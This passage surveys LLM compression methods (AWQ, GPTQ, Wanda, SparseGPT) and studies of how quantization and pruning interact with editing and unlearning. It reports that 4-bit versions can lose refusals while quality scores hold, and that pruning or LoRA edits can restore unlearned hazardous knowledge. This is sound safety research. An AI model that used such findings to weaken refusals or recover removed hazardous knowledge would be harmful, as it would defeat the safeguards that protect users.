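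*Towards Green AI* (2026), an evaluation of quantized models' energy use, explains that using two levels of precision in one matrix complicates the hardware's work. AWQ avoids this by multiplying the weights in an important channel by a factor before rounding and dividing the channel's input by the same factor. For example, if weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, the weight 0.37 normally becomes 0.4, an error of 0.03. With a factor of 2, it doubles to 0.74 and rounds to 0.7, which has the effect of 0.35, an error of 0.02. The largest possible error falls from 0.05 to 0.025.

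Doubling the weights in the most important 1% of channels cut OPT-6.7B's perplexity to 11.92. Multiplying them by 4 was slightly worse, at 12.36, because the enlarged weights more often became the largest in their group and made the grid coarser for the other weights in it. AWQ therefore searches for a compromise, scaling each channel by a factor based on the average size of its input. This lowered perplexity to 11.39, as good as leaving 1% of the channels unrounded.

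Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ can fit its sample text too closely, while AWQ uses only the average size of each input and so depends less on the sample. Both methods evaluate a rounded layer by its output on ordinary text, and neither tests whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

### Choosing weights to remove

*Pruning* sets weights to zero. The simplest kind, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest weights. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, found that magnitude pruning could remove only 10% of the weights in a 175-billion-weight model before accuracy fell, and the model collapsed beyond 30%. A small weight can matter a lot if its input is large, and in big language models a few inputs are about 100 times larger than the rest.

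Wanda, by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, takes this into account. It scores each weight by its absolute value multiplied by the overall size of its input on sample text:

score = |w| × ‖x‖

Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.37 with an input of size 1 scores 0.37, while a weight of 0.05 with an input of size 20 scores 1, so Wanda removes the larger weight first. It compares only weights that feed the same output, so every output loses the same share of its weights, and it doesn't adjust the weights that remain.

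SparseGPT also adjusts the weights it keeps, much as GPTQ does. Its score for a weight is w² / [H⁻¹]_mm, where m is the weight's position. This measures the error that remains after the other weights are adjusted. If two weights, 0.37 and 0.26, receive nearly the same input, SparseGPT can remove the 0.26 and raise the other to 0.63 with almost no change in the output, whereas Wanda would leave the other at 0.37. Wanda's score doesn't account for such relationships between inputs, and it is up to 300 times faster to compute.

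The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks after removing half the weights from two Llama-2 models.

| Method | 7B, any positions | 7B, 2:4 pattern | 70B, any positions | 70B, 2:4 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 59.7 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| Magnitude | 51.1 | 45.6 | 60.9 | 60.0 |
| Wanda | 56.2 | 48.8 | 67.0 | 64.1 |
| SparseGPT | 56.2 | 50.9 | 67.3 | 63.9 |

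Removing half the large model's weights has almost no effect on its performance on these tasks. The 7-billion-weight model, which is close in size to the company's, drops 3.5 points, or 9 to 11 points if the weights are removed in the pattern that makes the arithmetic faster. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a paper on compressing a Polish language model, still describes Wanda as competitive with SparseGPT.

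### Why pruning and quantization do not commute

The order of pruning and rounding matters because the second method works on weights that the first has already changed. Many developers who use both have assumed that the order makes no difference. For example, a group might have the weights 0.7, 0.44 and 0.37, with one to be removed and the rest rounded to the nearest 0.1. Pruning first removes 0.37, and rounding then turns 0.44 into 0.4, for a total error of 0.37 + 0.04 = 0.41. Rounding first turns both 0.44 and 0.37 into 0.4, so magnitude pruning could then remove either. If it removes the original 0.44, the total error is 0.44 + 0.03 = 0.47.

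Applied separately to the original weights, pruning would cause an error of 0.37 and rounding an error of 0.07, which add up to 0.44. Harma and colleagues proved that the error from pruning first and then rounding never exceeds the sum of the two separate errors, while rounding first can exceed it by up to twice the largest rounding error for every weight removed. Their proof covers magnitude pruning and rounding grids whose step depends on the largest weight. Magnitude pruning never removes the largest weight, so it leaves the grid unchanged.

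The guarantee applies to errors in the weights. The same researchers proved that applying the two methods in either order can cause more error in a layer's output than the methods cause separately.

In their experiments, pruning before quantization gave better results in every setting. Llama-2 7B started with a perplexity of 5.12. With half its weights removed and the rest at 8 bits, its perplexity was 6.94 when pruning came first and 8.13 when quantization did. With the 2:4 pattern, the figures were 9.37 and 14.65. However, the fine-tuning also differed between the two orders. When pruning came first, the researchers fine-tuned the pruned model and then quantized it once. When quantization came first, they quantized and pruned again at every step of the fine-tuning. Pruning first also gave better results in a smaller test without fine-tuning, on a model with 125 million weights.

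Chhawri, Mahadik and Rooj (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models*, added *distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate a larger one. On Qwen2.5-3B, an open model from Alibaba, the best sequence was pruning, distillation and then quantization, which made the model 3.68 times smaller. Sequences that quantized early did badly because the 4-bit format doesn't allow further training, so the weights had to be converted back to higher precision and later rounded a second time. With the best sequence, the overall quality score fell from 0.83 to 0.73, but the score for following the prompt fell much further, from 0.67 to 0.30. That drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the sequence preserves strong instruction-following.

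### The Progressive Intensity Hypothesis

In *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?* (March 2026), Kim, Choi and colleagues dispute that pruning should always come first. Their Progressive Intensity Hypothesis is that the weaker compression should come first, whether that is pruning or quantization.

They define a method's strength as how much performance the model loses when that method is used alone. To put pruning and quantization on one scale, they convert each level of pruning into the amount of quantization that does equal harm. Suppose a model scores 70% when quantization shrinks it by a factor of two and 60% when quantization shrinks it by a factor of four. A pruned model that scores 65% then counts as compressed by a factor of three, whatever its actual size.

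The hypothesis is that the advantage of applying method A before method B grows as B becomes stronger relative to A. This describes a trend but doesn't specify the point at which one order becomes better than the other. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which order will work better in a given case or by how much.

Their proof needs several assumptions:

- An error in one layer does not affect the error in another.
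- The loss of performance is proportional to the sum of the squared errors.
- Pruning does little harm, and quantization errors are small and scatter evenly around the original values.
- Each unit of the model ends up either pruned or quantized, never partly both.

The assumption about layers is the most doubtful, because each layer's output is the next one's input, and Harma and colleagues measured errors that grew from layer to layer. The last assumption fails when pruning removes single weights from a group that shares a step size, as SparseGPT and Wanda do. Kim and colleagues argue that the trend still holds in that case. The proof also keeps the amount of pruning fixed and varies only the quantization. The trend can break under heavier pruning, extensive retraining, or compression so severe that the model collapses.

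The trend mostly held in tests on three Llama models and two Mistral models, with 5–30% of weights pruned and quantization to 4–8 bits. The table shows how much lower perplexity was when quantization came before pruning, in an experiment that removed 5% of a model. A negative number means that pruning first was better. SLEB removes whole blocks of layers.

| Bits | SparseGPT | SLEB |
|---|---|---|
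| 8 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.013 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.017 | −0.057 |
| 4 | −49.899 | −9.379 |

At 8 bits, the order of pruning and quantization made no practical difference. At 4 bits, quantizing before pruning with SparseGPT was disastrous. Light pruning is much weaker than 4-bit quantization, so under both the new hypothesis and the older proof, pruning should come first. The two give different orders when pruning is the stronger method. In that case, quantizing first often had only a marginal benefit in language models, but a much larger one in image models.

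The quantization in these tests was harsher than the usual GPTQ or AWQ because it rounded the activations as well as the weights. The tests used QuaRot, which multiplies the weights by a rotation matrix to spread out extreme values. This rotation makes later pruning less accurate. Removing 40% of Llama-3 8B's weights with SparseGPT gave a perplexity of 8.5 without the rotation and 98.2 with it, so some of the harm from quantizing first may come from the rotation. A company that wants a lightly pruned 4-bit model should still prune first, since no result here favors quantizing first for that combination.

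### Refusals can fail while quality holds

Perplexity and accuracy show whether a compressed model is still competent. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, June 2026) tested whether they also show if it is still safe. The audit covered 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models from four families. Eleven were 4-bit versions made with AWQ or GPTQ. Most of the others were in GGUF, the file format used by llama.cpp, at about 2 to 8 bits.

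Kadadekar measured quality by comparing each model's answers with reference answers and scoring the answers for coherence. The safety tests covered refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness, and bias. The bias test used BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers. Kadadekar called a version a *hidden danger* if its quality improved or fell by no more than 2 percentage points from the original's, while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points.

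Nine versions met this definition, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. Refusals fell by 12 to 68 points in these nine. BERTScore, the quality measure in the table, scores how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
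| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, about 3 bits | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, about 2 bits | +2.39 | −12.27 |

A company that looked only at quality scores would have approved both 4-bit versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and might even have preferred them to the original. A change in style or length that brought the answers closer to the references is a more plausible explanation for the eight-point gain after rounding than better writing. If so, the quality tests were already a weak check.

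Kadadekar also compared 36 pairs of a quality measure and a safety measure. In every pair, the two measures rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others, so no quality score could replace a safety test across all six models. The hidden-danger label depends only on refusals. It would not apply to a version that became more biased but still refused harmful requests, so the audit is much weaker evidence about fairness than about refusals.

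The number of bits did not explain the differences between formats. Kadadekar used a language model as a judge to measure refusals. By that measure, no GGUF version at about 4 bits or more changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points, while the largest change was 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. The 12-to-68 range comes from a direct measure of refusal, which sometimes disagreed badly with the judge. For one version of Mistral-7B, the refusal rates from the judge and from matching typical refusal phrases were 65 points apart. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabeled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and all nine hidden dangers kept their label.

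The audit only tested models with up to about 7 billion weights, using single-message prompts in English, and no human checked the labels. The 10-point threshold was Kadadekar's own choice. With a threshold of 15 points, six of the nine versions would remain, all of them AWQ or GPTQ. The exact cutoff therefore affects the count but not the finding that refusals can collapse unnoticed.

Kadadekar also looked inside the models for the reason some versions failed. Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was true of both safe and dangerous versions, so it cannot explain the failures. Earlier work had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations. That direction was almost the same in every quantized version as in the original.

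The wording of refusals was a better warning sign. Versions that had lost refusals also began their remaining refusals in more varied ways. An index of this variation flagged all nine hidden dangers and one borderline case, and it cleared 23 of the 45 compressed versions. Kadadekar calibrated the index on the same versions, so another company would have to recalibrate it before using it.

### Whether quantization does more than noise

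*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reviews other audits that found milder or mixed effects. Kharinaev and colleagues compared 66 quantized versions and found no consistently safest method. Prasad and Pal found little change at 4 bits, and some of their models refused more often after quantization. Wu and colleagues studied 16 models and concluded that quantization makes a model's decisions less clear-cut instead of adding random noise.

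In a November 2026 study, Kaya tested whether the specific errors from rounding cause the changes, or whether any disturbance of the same size would. Kaya ran two tests on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights each. In the *forced start*, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue. In the *free start*, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and answered from the beginning.

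Two of the three models changed significantly, in opposite directions. With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests at 4 bits, up from 18.0% at full precision. Kaya's own labels for a sample of the answers gave a larger increase of 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. With a free start, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts at 4 bits, down from 45.0%. Its refusal rate for harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 points, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

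To find the cause, Kaya calculated the rounding error E for each weight matrix W, where the 4-bit model's weights are W + E. Three control models had the same errors in shuffled positions, and three had random noise of the same size. Another control, the mirror model W − E, reversed the sign of every error. The table shows how each version's rate of harmful or compliant answers differed from the original's, in percentage points.

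| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit model | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Average of six random controls | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Mirror model | −3.0 | +3.7 |

The effect depended on more than the size of the disturbance, since the random controls hardly changed on average. Reversing the errors appeared to reverse the effect, although neither result from reversed errors was statistically significant alone. When Kaya scaled the real errors up or down, the effect changed almost in proportion. At half their real size, the errors lowered Llama-3.2-3B's rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts by 5.8 points but barely affected how well it predicted ordinary answers, so a perplexity check would probably have missed the change.

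Quantization therefore had a larger effect in these two cases than random noise did on average. Individual random changes also had an effect, though. Llama-3.2-3B's six random controls ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, and the three with shuffled errors averaged almost half the effect of quantization. Six controls give only a rough idea of how much the effect of noise varies. Quantizing a model to 4 bits disturbs it in one particular way, and the effect on refusals may be large, small or in the unexpected direction.

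This may explain why audits disagree even about the same model. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama-3.2-3B refused over 20 points less than the original. Kaya's AWQ version of that model showed no significant change, and the GPTQ version complied less often. The two researchers used different software to make the versions and different prompts to test them, so a method's name and bit width aren't enough to predict its effect. In both studies, though, the common 4-bit GGUF format caused little or no overall change in refusals.

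Individual answers are a poor guide in such comparisons. Even the 8-bit versions, whose predictions were nearly the same as the original models', got a different label on 3–10% of the forced-start answers. Changes toward and away from harm roughly cancelled out. So a tester should run the same prompts on both versions and compare the overall rates, using an 8-bit version as a baseline for ordinary variation.

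### Repairs

One repair stores the weights that matter for safety at higher precision. A developer could find these weights by comparing activations on harmful and harmless prompts, as Kadadekar did to select the top 5% of neurons in each layer. If 5% of an 8-billion-weight model stayed at 16 bits and the rest took 4.5 bits, the model would need about 5.1 gigabytes instead of 4.5. This repair may not address the cause, since extra error in those neurons did not distinguish the dangerous versions from the safe ones.

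General increases in precision did not reliably help in Kaya's tests. Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start increase was 4.1 points with groups of 32 weights, compared with 6.2 with groups of 64, but it was 8.0 points with a recipe that stored some weights at 6 bits. With AWQ, which protects the weights that matter for ordinary text, the increase was 4.8 points.

Another approach adds a safety term to the objective that the quantization program minimizes:

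‖WX − ŴX‖² + λ × L_safety

L_safety is a penalty for losing safe behavior, and λ sets its strength. The penalty can determine how to round a model weight when ordinary text doesn't favor either option. With a step of 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.35 is equally far from 0.3 and 0.4, but one of the two may preserve refusals better. In Kaya's mirror models, errors of the same size had opposite effects when their signs changed, which suggests that such choices could matter. Kadadekar cites two related methods. Wee and colleagues add a *contrastive* loss, which rewards a model for resembling a good example and differing from a bad one. Tan and colleagues' Q-realign combines quantization with a new round of safety training. Kadadekar tested neither method and recommends measuring refusals directly when using such a repair.

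The simplest remedy is to round the weights less. None of Kaya's 8-bit versions changed a rate significantly after correction for the number of tests. But an 8-bit version takes about 8.5 bits per weight, so the company's model would need 8.5 gigabytes and would not fit on an 8-gigabyte graphics card. If the company has already bought such cards, it can make several 4-bit versions with different methods, run the same harmful and harmless requests on each, and keep the one whose refusal rates are closest to the original's.

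## Experiments that combine editing, unlearning and compression

A 4-bit model that still refuses harmful requests may have lost the 50 corrections or kept its hazardous knowledge. To see how editing, unlearning and compression affect one another, Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied several of these changes to the same model and measured what remained of each. They tested 417 combinations and presented the results in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

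### How the experiments worked

Kolbeinsson and colleagues define an intervention φ as a combination of four things:

- an operator ω, which takes a model f and returns a changed one
- settings γ, such as the number of bits, which control the strength of the change
- a loss ℓ, which the operator tries to reduce
- a criterion κ, which scores the result from 0 to 1, where higher is better

For MEMIT, the operator changes weights in layers 4 to 8, and the settings include a weighting factor of 15,000 that protects old knowledge. The loss falls as the new answers become more probable, and the criterion is edit success. Applying intervention φ₁ and then φ₂ to a model f produces φ₂(φ₁(f)), which the researchers can score on either intervention's criterion.

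The experiments used ten methods. The editing methods were MEMIT, LoRA and a short run of ordinary fine-tuning. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU. The compression methods were Wanda and SparseGPT, which prune weights, and AWQ and GPTQ, which quantize them. The main model was Llama-3 8B. Each editing score is an average over 10 batches of 50 facts from zsRE. Pruning removed between 25% and 75% of the weights, and quantization reduced each weight from 16 bits to between 2 and 8.

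The editing scores give partial credit. For each question, the researchers compare the tokens in the model's answer with those in the correct one and calculate

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's tokens that are correct and R the share of the correct tokens that the model produced. If both answers have four tokens and three of them match, F1 is 0.75. An edit success of 0.79 therefore doesn't mean that exactly 79% of the edits worked.

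Unmodified Llama-3 8B scored 62% on MMLU and 58% on WMDP. Used alone, fine-tuning reached an edit success of 0.99, LoRA 1.00 and MEMIT 0.89. RMU alone lowered WMDP to 29% and MMLU to 57%. Gradient difference lowered WMDP to 26% and MMLU to 52%, while gradient ascent lowered WMDP to only 46% and MMLU to 50%.

In these experiments, "compression first" means that the researchers compressed the model, decompressed it, edited it, and compressed it again with the same method. They did this because most compression methods require an engineer to decompress the model before changing its weights. The edits in this group therefore went through compression too, and the results don't apply to a model that stays in 4 bits while an engineer edits it.

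### Order-free error and order sensitivity

*Order-free error* is how far the better of the two orders falls short of a perfect score:

1 − max(κ(φ₂(φ₁(f))), κ(φ₁(φ₂(f))))

*Order sensitivity* is the difference between the two orders:

|κ(φ₂(φ₁(f))) − κ(φ₁(φ₂(f)))|

Both measures can also cover a range of settings. Plotting the score against compression strength gives one curve for each order. The error is then the area above the higher curve, and the sensitivity is the area between the two. The main results use one setting for each method: 25% of weights removed for pruning and 4 bits for quantization.

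The paper defines the error inconsistently. Its text describes the better order, but its formula has "min" where the formula above has "max", which would select the worse order. The reported results match the text. For fine-tuning combined with GPTQ, the paper reports an error of 0.21 and a sensitivity of 0.36. If the error refers to the better order, that order scored 1 − 0.21 = 0.79 and the other scored 0.79 − 0.36 = 0.43. The detailed results list 0.79 and 0.44, and the difference in the last digit is due to rounding. If the error referred to the worse order, the better one would have scored 0.79 + 0.36 = 1.15, which is impossible because the maximum score is 1.

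An error of zero is unrealistic on some tests. The unmodified model scores 0.62 on MMLU, which is an error of 0.38, so a combination with an error of 0.40 has done almost no harm. On WMDP, where the goal is a low score, the error equals the model's accuracy and the target is about 0.25. The locality results are hardly usable because even the unedited model scored only 0.04 on the strict test of unrelated questions. Kolbeinsson and colleagues count how often each method outperforms competing methods, and MEMIT leads the editors with 14 wins, but four of those come from locality.

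Sensitivity to the order of updates can be low because the edits fail in both orders. Fine-tuning combined with gradient ascent, for example, has a sensitivity of only 0.07 on edit success because the scores are 0 in one order and 0.07 in the other.

### Edits and compression

The table gives edit success for each pair in both orders.

| Compression | Fine-tuning, edit first | Fine-tuning, compress first | MEMIT, edit first | MEMIT, compress first | LoRA, edit first | LoRA, compress first |
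|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 25% removed | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| SparseGPT, 25% removed | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

Compressing first was generally better with pruning and AWQ, and editing first was better with GPTQ. In the two exceptions, LoRA with SparseGPT and MEMIT with AWQ, the two orders differ by only 0.01. Gaps that small mean little here, because MEMIT scored 0.89 alone but 0.94 after rounding to 8 bits, and rounding is unlikely to improve an edit.

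GPTQ did the most damage, and the damage was more apparent on reworded questions. With LoRA edits, the score on those questions was 0.41 when editing came before GPTQ and 0.14 when it came after. With AWQ, the corresponding scores were 0.60 and 0.74. A company that quantizes its model to 4 bits can therefore lose most of its corrections or keep nearly all of them, depending on the method.

The order of editing and pruning matters more as pruning becomes heavier. When SparseGPT removed 45% of the weights, fine-tuning edits scored 0.64 if made before pruning and 0.96 if made after. At 55%, the scores were 0.33 and 0.95. The pattern is less clear for MEMIT. At 45%, it scored 0.62 with SparseGPT in either order. With Wanda, it scored 0.75 when editing came first and 0.72 when pruning did.

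At 8 bits every editor scored at least 0.94 in both orders. At 2 bits the model itself collapsed, and almost no edit worked.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) offers a clue to why pruning can undo edits. It describes a program that reverses edits by learning which weights to set to zero. Removing 4.5% of the weights in one edited layer reversed 82% of MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL, and in most cases the model's original answer came back. Removing the same weights also reversed edits that were not used to train the program. Many edits thus seem to depend on a small, shared set of weights and to hide the old fact without erasing it. Wanda and SparseGPT don't target those weights, but they may remove some of them by chance.

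Repeated rounding may explain the GPTQ results. Suppose the rounding step is 0.1 and an edit adds 0.03 to a weight. If the model has already been quantized, the weight sits on a grid point, such as 0.4. The edit moves it to 0.43, and the second rounding moves it back to 0.4. If the model is edited first, an unrounded weight of 0.43 becomes 0.46 and rounds to 0.5, whereas without the edit it would have rounded to 0.4. Some small edits therefore survive rounding, but only if editing comes first. This can't be the full explanation, because AWQ also rounds twice, yet fine-tuning and LoRA worked better with AWQ in the opposite order.

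In *CACHE-UK*, Lakra and Feng (2026) made a series of edits about British companies to a 3-billion-weight model, keeping it in 4 bits throughout instead of recompressing it. They wrote the changes into a separate LoRA matrix. With all five editors they compared, the model gave the new answer almost every time when the prompt repeated the edit's wording. On rewordings, the adapted version of MEMIT succeeded 12% of the time and their own method 28%. Lakra and Feng blame the coarse 4-bit grid for these low rates, but every model in the comparison used 4 bits, so the experiment can't separate the effect of quantization from that of the editors or the long series of edits. They also ran each method only once.

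### Why MMLU misses lost edits

The 24 models in the table above scored between 57% and 60% on MMLU, but their edit success ranged from 0.21 to 1.00. MMLU scores would therefore be almost no help to a company trying to choose the model in which its corrections worked best.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied MEMIT, an editing method, and Wanda, a pruning method, in both orders. The model scored 59% on MMLU either way, giving an order sensitivity of 0.00, but the order sensitivity for edit success was 0.24. MMLU has no questions about the edited facts, so its scores don't show whether the edits were lost.

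The general point is sound, but the example is weak evidence for it. With editing first, MEMIT scored 0.70 after Wanda removed 25% of the weights and 0.85 after it removed 35%, although heavier pruning should do more harm. The chat version of the same model scored 0.94 where the base version scored 0.70, and the order made little difference for two other models. The standard error of the 0.24 difference is only 0.03, so the choice of facts is unlikely to explain it. Something specific to that combination of model, methods and pruning level probably went wrong.

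Fine-tuning with GPTQ is a better example. Its edit success was 0.79 in one order and 0.44 in the other, while MMLU accuracy was 59% and 58%.

A model can also score poorly on MMLU even though its edits work. When SparseGPT removed 65% of the model's weights before editing, the edited model scored 29% on MMLU, close to chance, but 0.89 on edit success. It could repeat its corrections but do little else, so the company needs both tests.

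*Composing Knowledge and Compression Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found that compression undoes edits faster than it lowers general performance. The later version found the same pattern. When SparseGPT removed 45% of an edited model's weights instead of 25%, the MMLU score fell from 60% to 53%, and the success of edits made by fine-tuning fell from 0.96 to 0.64.

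### Unlearning and compression

Unlearning usually works better in the opposite order to the one that suits most edits. The table shows results in percent for RMU and gradient difference. A good result is about 25% on WMDP and close to 62% on MMLU.

| Pair | WMDP, unlearn first | WMDP, compress first | MMLU, unlearn first | MMLU, compress first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU and Wanda | 29 | 32 | 56 | 57 |
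| RMU and SparseGPT | 28 | 31 | 56 | 57 |
| RMU and AWQ | 29 | 27 | 56 | 55 |
| RMU and GPTQ | 27 | 45 | 53 | 58 |
| Gradient difference and Wanda | 35 | 52 | 58 | 57 |
| Gradient difference and SparseGPT | 27 | 50 | 58 | 48 |
| Gradient difference and AWQ | 24 | 24 | 35 | 42 |
| Gradient difference and GPTQ | 24 | 27 | 32 | 56 |

Order mattered most for RMU when the researchers combined it with GPTQ. When they compressed the model first, it scored 45% on WMDP, which means it could answer about 27% of the questions without guessing. The unmodified model could answer about 44%, so RMU left about three-fifths of the hazardous knowledge in place. When they applied RMU first, almost none remained that the test could detect.

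AWQ is an exception, since RMU's WMDP score was slightly lower when compression came first. Gradient difference with GPTQ is another exception. Unlearning first gave the lower WMDP score but damaged the model so badly that its MMLU score fell to 32%. Compressing first was much better overall, with scores of 27% on WMDP and 56% on MMLU.

Order-free error has a weakness because it picks the better order separately for each test, so it can combine results that no single model achieved. For gradient difference and GPTQ, the order-free error is 0.24 on WMDP, from unlearning first, and 0.44 on MMLU, from compressing first.

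Pruning also brought back unlearned knowledge. After gradient difference alone, the model answered 26% of WMDP's hazardous questions correctly. The score rose to 35% when Wanda then removed 25% of the weights, and to 46% when it removed 45%, even though the model became less capable in general. With RMU, the score stayed between 28% and 29% over the same range of pruning.

Gradient ascent led to lower WMDP scores when SparseGPT or GPTQ was applied first, but these results hardly count as successes because the model lost other abilities too. With GPTQ first, the WMDP score fell to 34% and the MMLU score to 38%. Gradient ascent also made the model useless at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity too large for the software to record.

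The results for gradient difference should be interpreted with caution. Rounding to 8 bits had no measurable effect on the unmodified model's MMLU score. After gradient difference, the 8-bit versions scored 35%, compared with 52% before rounding and 58% after light pruning. These differences may come from variation between separate runs of the method, although the researchers report that repeated unlearning runs varied by only about half a percentage point. The paper also gives two values, 400 and 40, for the weight on retaining other knowledge.

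A newer unlearning method appears much less sensitive to order. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports WMDP scores of 25.1% when quantization to 8 bits came first and 25.4% when unlearning came first, compared with 24.4% at full precision. Quantizing to 4 bits first gave a score of 26.3%. At 8 bits, quantizing first did slightly better, the opposite of what Kolbeinsson and colleagues found for RMU and GPTQ, which suggests that the best order depends on the unlearning method.

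### Edits and unlearning

The next table shows that unlearning can erase corrections made by editing, and that editing can restore what unlearning removed. Edit success is scored from 0 to 1, and WMDP scores are percentages.

| Pair | Edit success, edit first | Edit success, unlearn first | WMDP, edit first | WMDP, unlearn first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU and fine-tuning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 28 | 32 |
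| RMU and MEMIT | 0.96 | 0.97 | 29 | 30 |
| RMU and LoRA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30 | 29 |
| Gradient difference and fine-tuning | 0.32 | 0.99 | 29 | 29 |
| Gradient difference and MEMIT | 0.53 | 0.93 | 26 | 28 |
| Gradient difference and LoRA | 0.44 | 1.00 | 30 | 54 |

With RMU as the unlearning method, the order of editing and unlearning changes edit success by at most 0.01. With gradient difference, the order changes it by 0.40 to 0.67, because unlearning after editing cut edit success by roughly 40% to 70%. Gradient ascent erased all the edits.

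The most worrying result is in the last row. After gradient difference had removed the hazardous knowledge, LoRA edits to 50 unrelated facts raised the WMDP score to 54%, close to the original 58%. Kolbeinsson and colleagues write that editing disrupts forgetting only when the unlearning method is gradient ascent, but their own LoRA result contradicts this. A company that used this pair of methods and tested only its edits would find that they all worked and would not notice that the unlearning had failed.

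RMU and MEMIT might have been compatible only because they changed different layers of the model (layer 3 for RMU, layers 4 to 8 for MEMIT). The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with both methods working on the same layers. Order sensitivity on edit success fell from 0.01 to 0.00, and the other scores barely changed. They conclude that compatibility depends on how precisely each method picks its targets, which are hazardous text for RMU and particular subjects for MEMIT.

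The facts they edited, however, were unrelated to biological weapons or cyberattacks. In *Resolving Editing-Unlearning Conflicts*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain why editing and unlearning are harder to combine when the material is related. Editing minimizes −log p for the new answers, while unlearning by gradient ascent minimizes log p for the old ones. If the two sets of text were identical, the losses would be exact opposites, and any small step that reduced one would increase the other. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that the conflict persists when the sets are not identical but similar enough.

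They then trained a model to edit and forget facts at the same time, using TOFU's invented author biographies. In most training steps the two goals pulled the weights in conflicting directions, more often when the facts to edit and the facts to forget were more alike. Their remedy keeps heavily conflicting updates in separate memories outside the original weights. Because the two goals shared each training step, the experiment doesn't show what happens when one update follows the other. It suggests a harder test for the company's model, such as correcting an answer about a vaccine while removing dangerous virology knowledge.

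### All three changes in one model

Kolbeinsson and colleagues also applied Wanda, RMU and MEMIT in all six orders to the base Llama-3 8B model and its chat-trained version, Llama-3 8B Instruct. All scores are in percent.

| Order | Base, edit success | Base, WMDP | Base, MMLU | Chat, edit success | Chat, WMDP | Chat, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, RMU, MEMIT | 99.2 | 30.8 | 56.4 | 86.7 | 31.5 | 57.6 |
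| Wanda, MEMIT, RMU | 95.9 | 31.3 | 55.2 | 99.1 | 34.7 | 59.1 |
| MEMIT, Wanda, RMU | 99.5 | 27.6 | 54.6 | 94.6 | 27.0 | 54.3 |
| MEMIT, RMU, Wanda | 99.5 | 28.0 | 54.2 | 91.5 | 27.4 | 54.6 |
| RMU, Wanda, MEMIT | 93.0 | 28.2 | 53.9 | 86.0 | 26.4 | 53.8 |
| RMU, MEMIT, Wanda | 94.7 | 28.2 | 54.3 | 74.8 | 26.3 | 54.5 |

No order of updates ruined either model. Across orders, MMLU scores varied by 2.5 points on the base model and 5.3 on the chat model, while edit success varied more, by 6.5 and 24.3 points.

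The researchers recommend compressing early, unlearning next and editing last, the order in the first row. On the base model, that order had the highest MMLU score and the best result on reworded questions, 93.7%. But on both models, the two orders that start with Wanda left more hazardous knowledge than any of the others. This conflicts with the recommendation but agrees with the results for pairs, where unlearning before pruning worked better.

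The table doesn't support the advice to edit last either. On both models, the two orders that begin with MEMIT had higher edit success than the two that end with it. On the chat model, the recommended order scored 86.7% on edits and 31.5% on WMDP, while MEMIT, then Wanda, then RMU scored 94.6% and 27.0%. However, this second order scored 3.3 points lower on MMLU. The best order depends on how much general ability a company would give up to remove more hazardous knowledge.

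These findings also add to the doubt about the result for MEMIT and Wanda. When editing came first, edit success on the base model was 70% with those two methods alone and 99.5% with RMU applied between or after them, even though RMU has no obvious way of repairing an edit.

None of the three-way experiments included quantization, so they don't cover the company's plan to store its model in 4 bits.

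### Other models and sizes

The researchers repeated a selection of pairs on Mistral 7B Instruct and Yi 1.5 9B Chat. The table gives order sensitivity on edit success.

| Pair | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Yi 1.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT and Wanda | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
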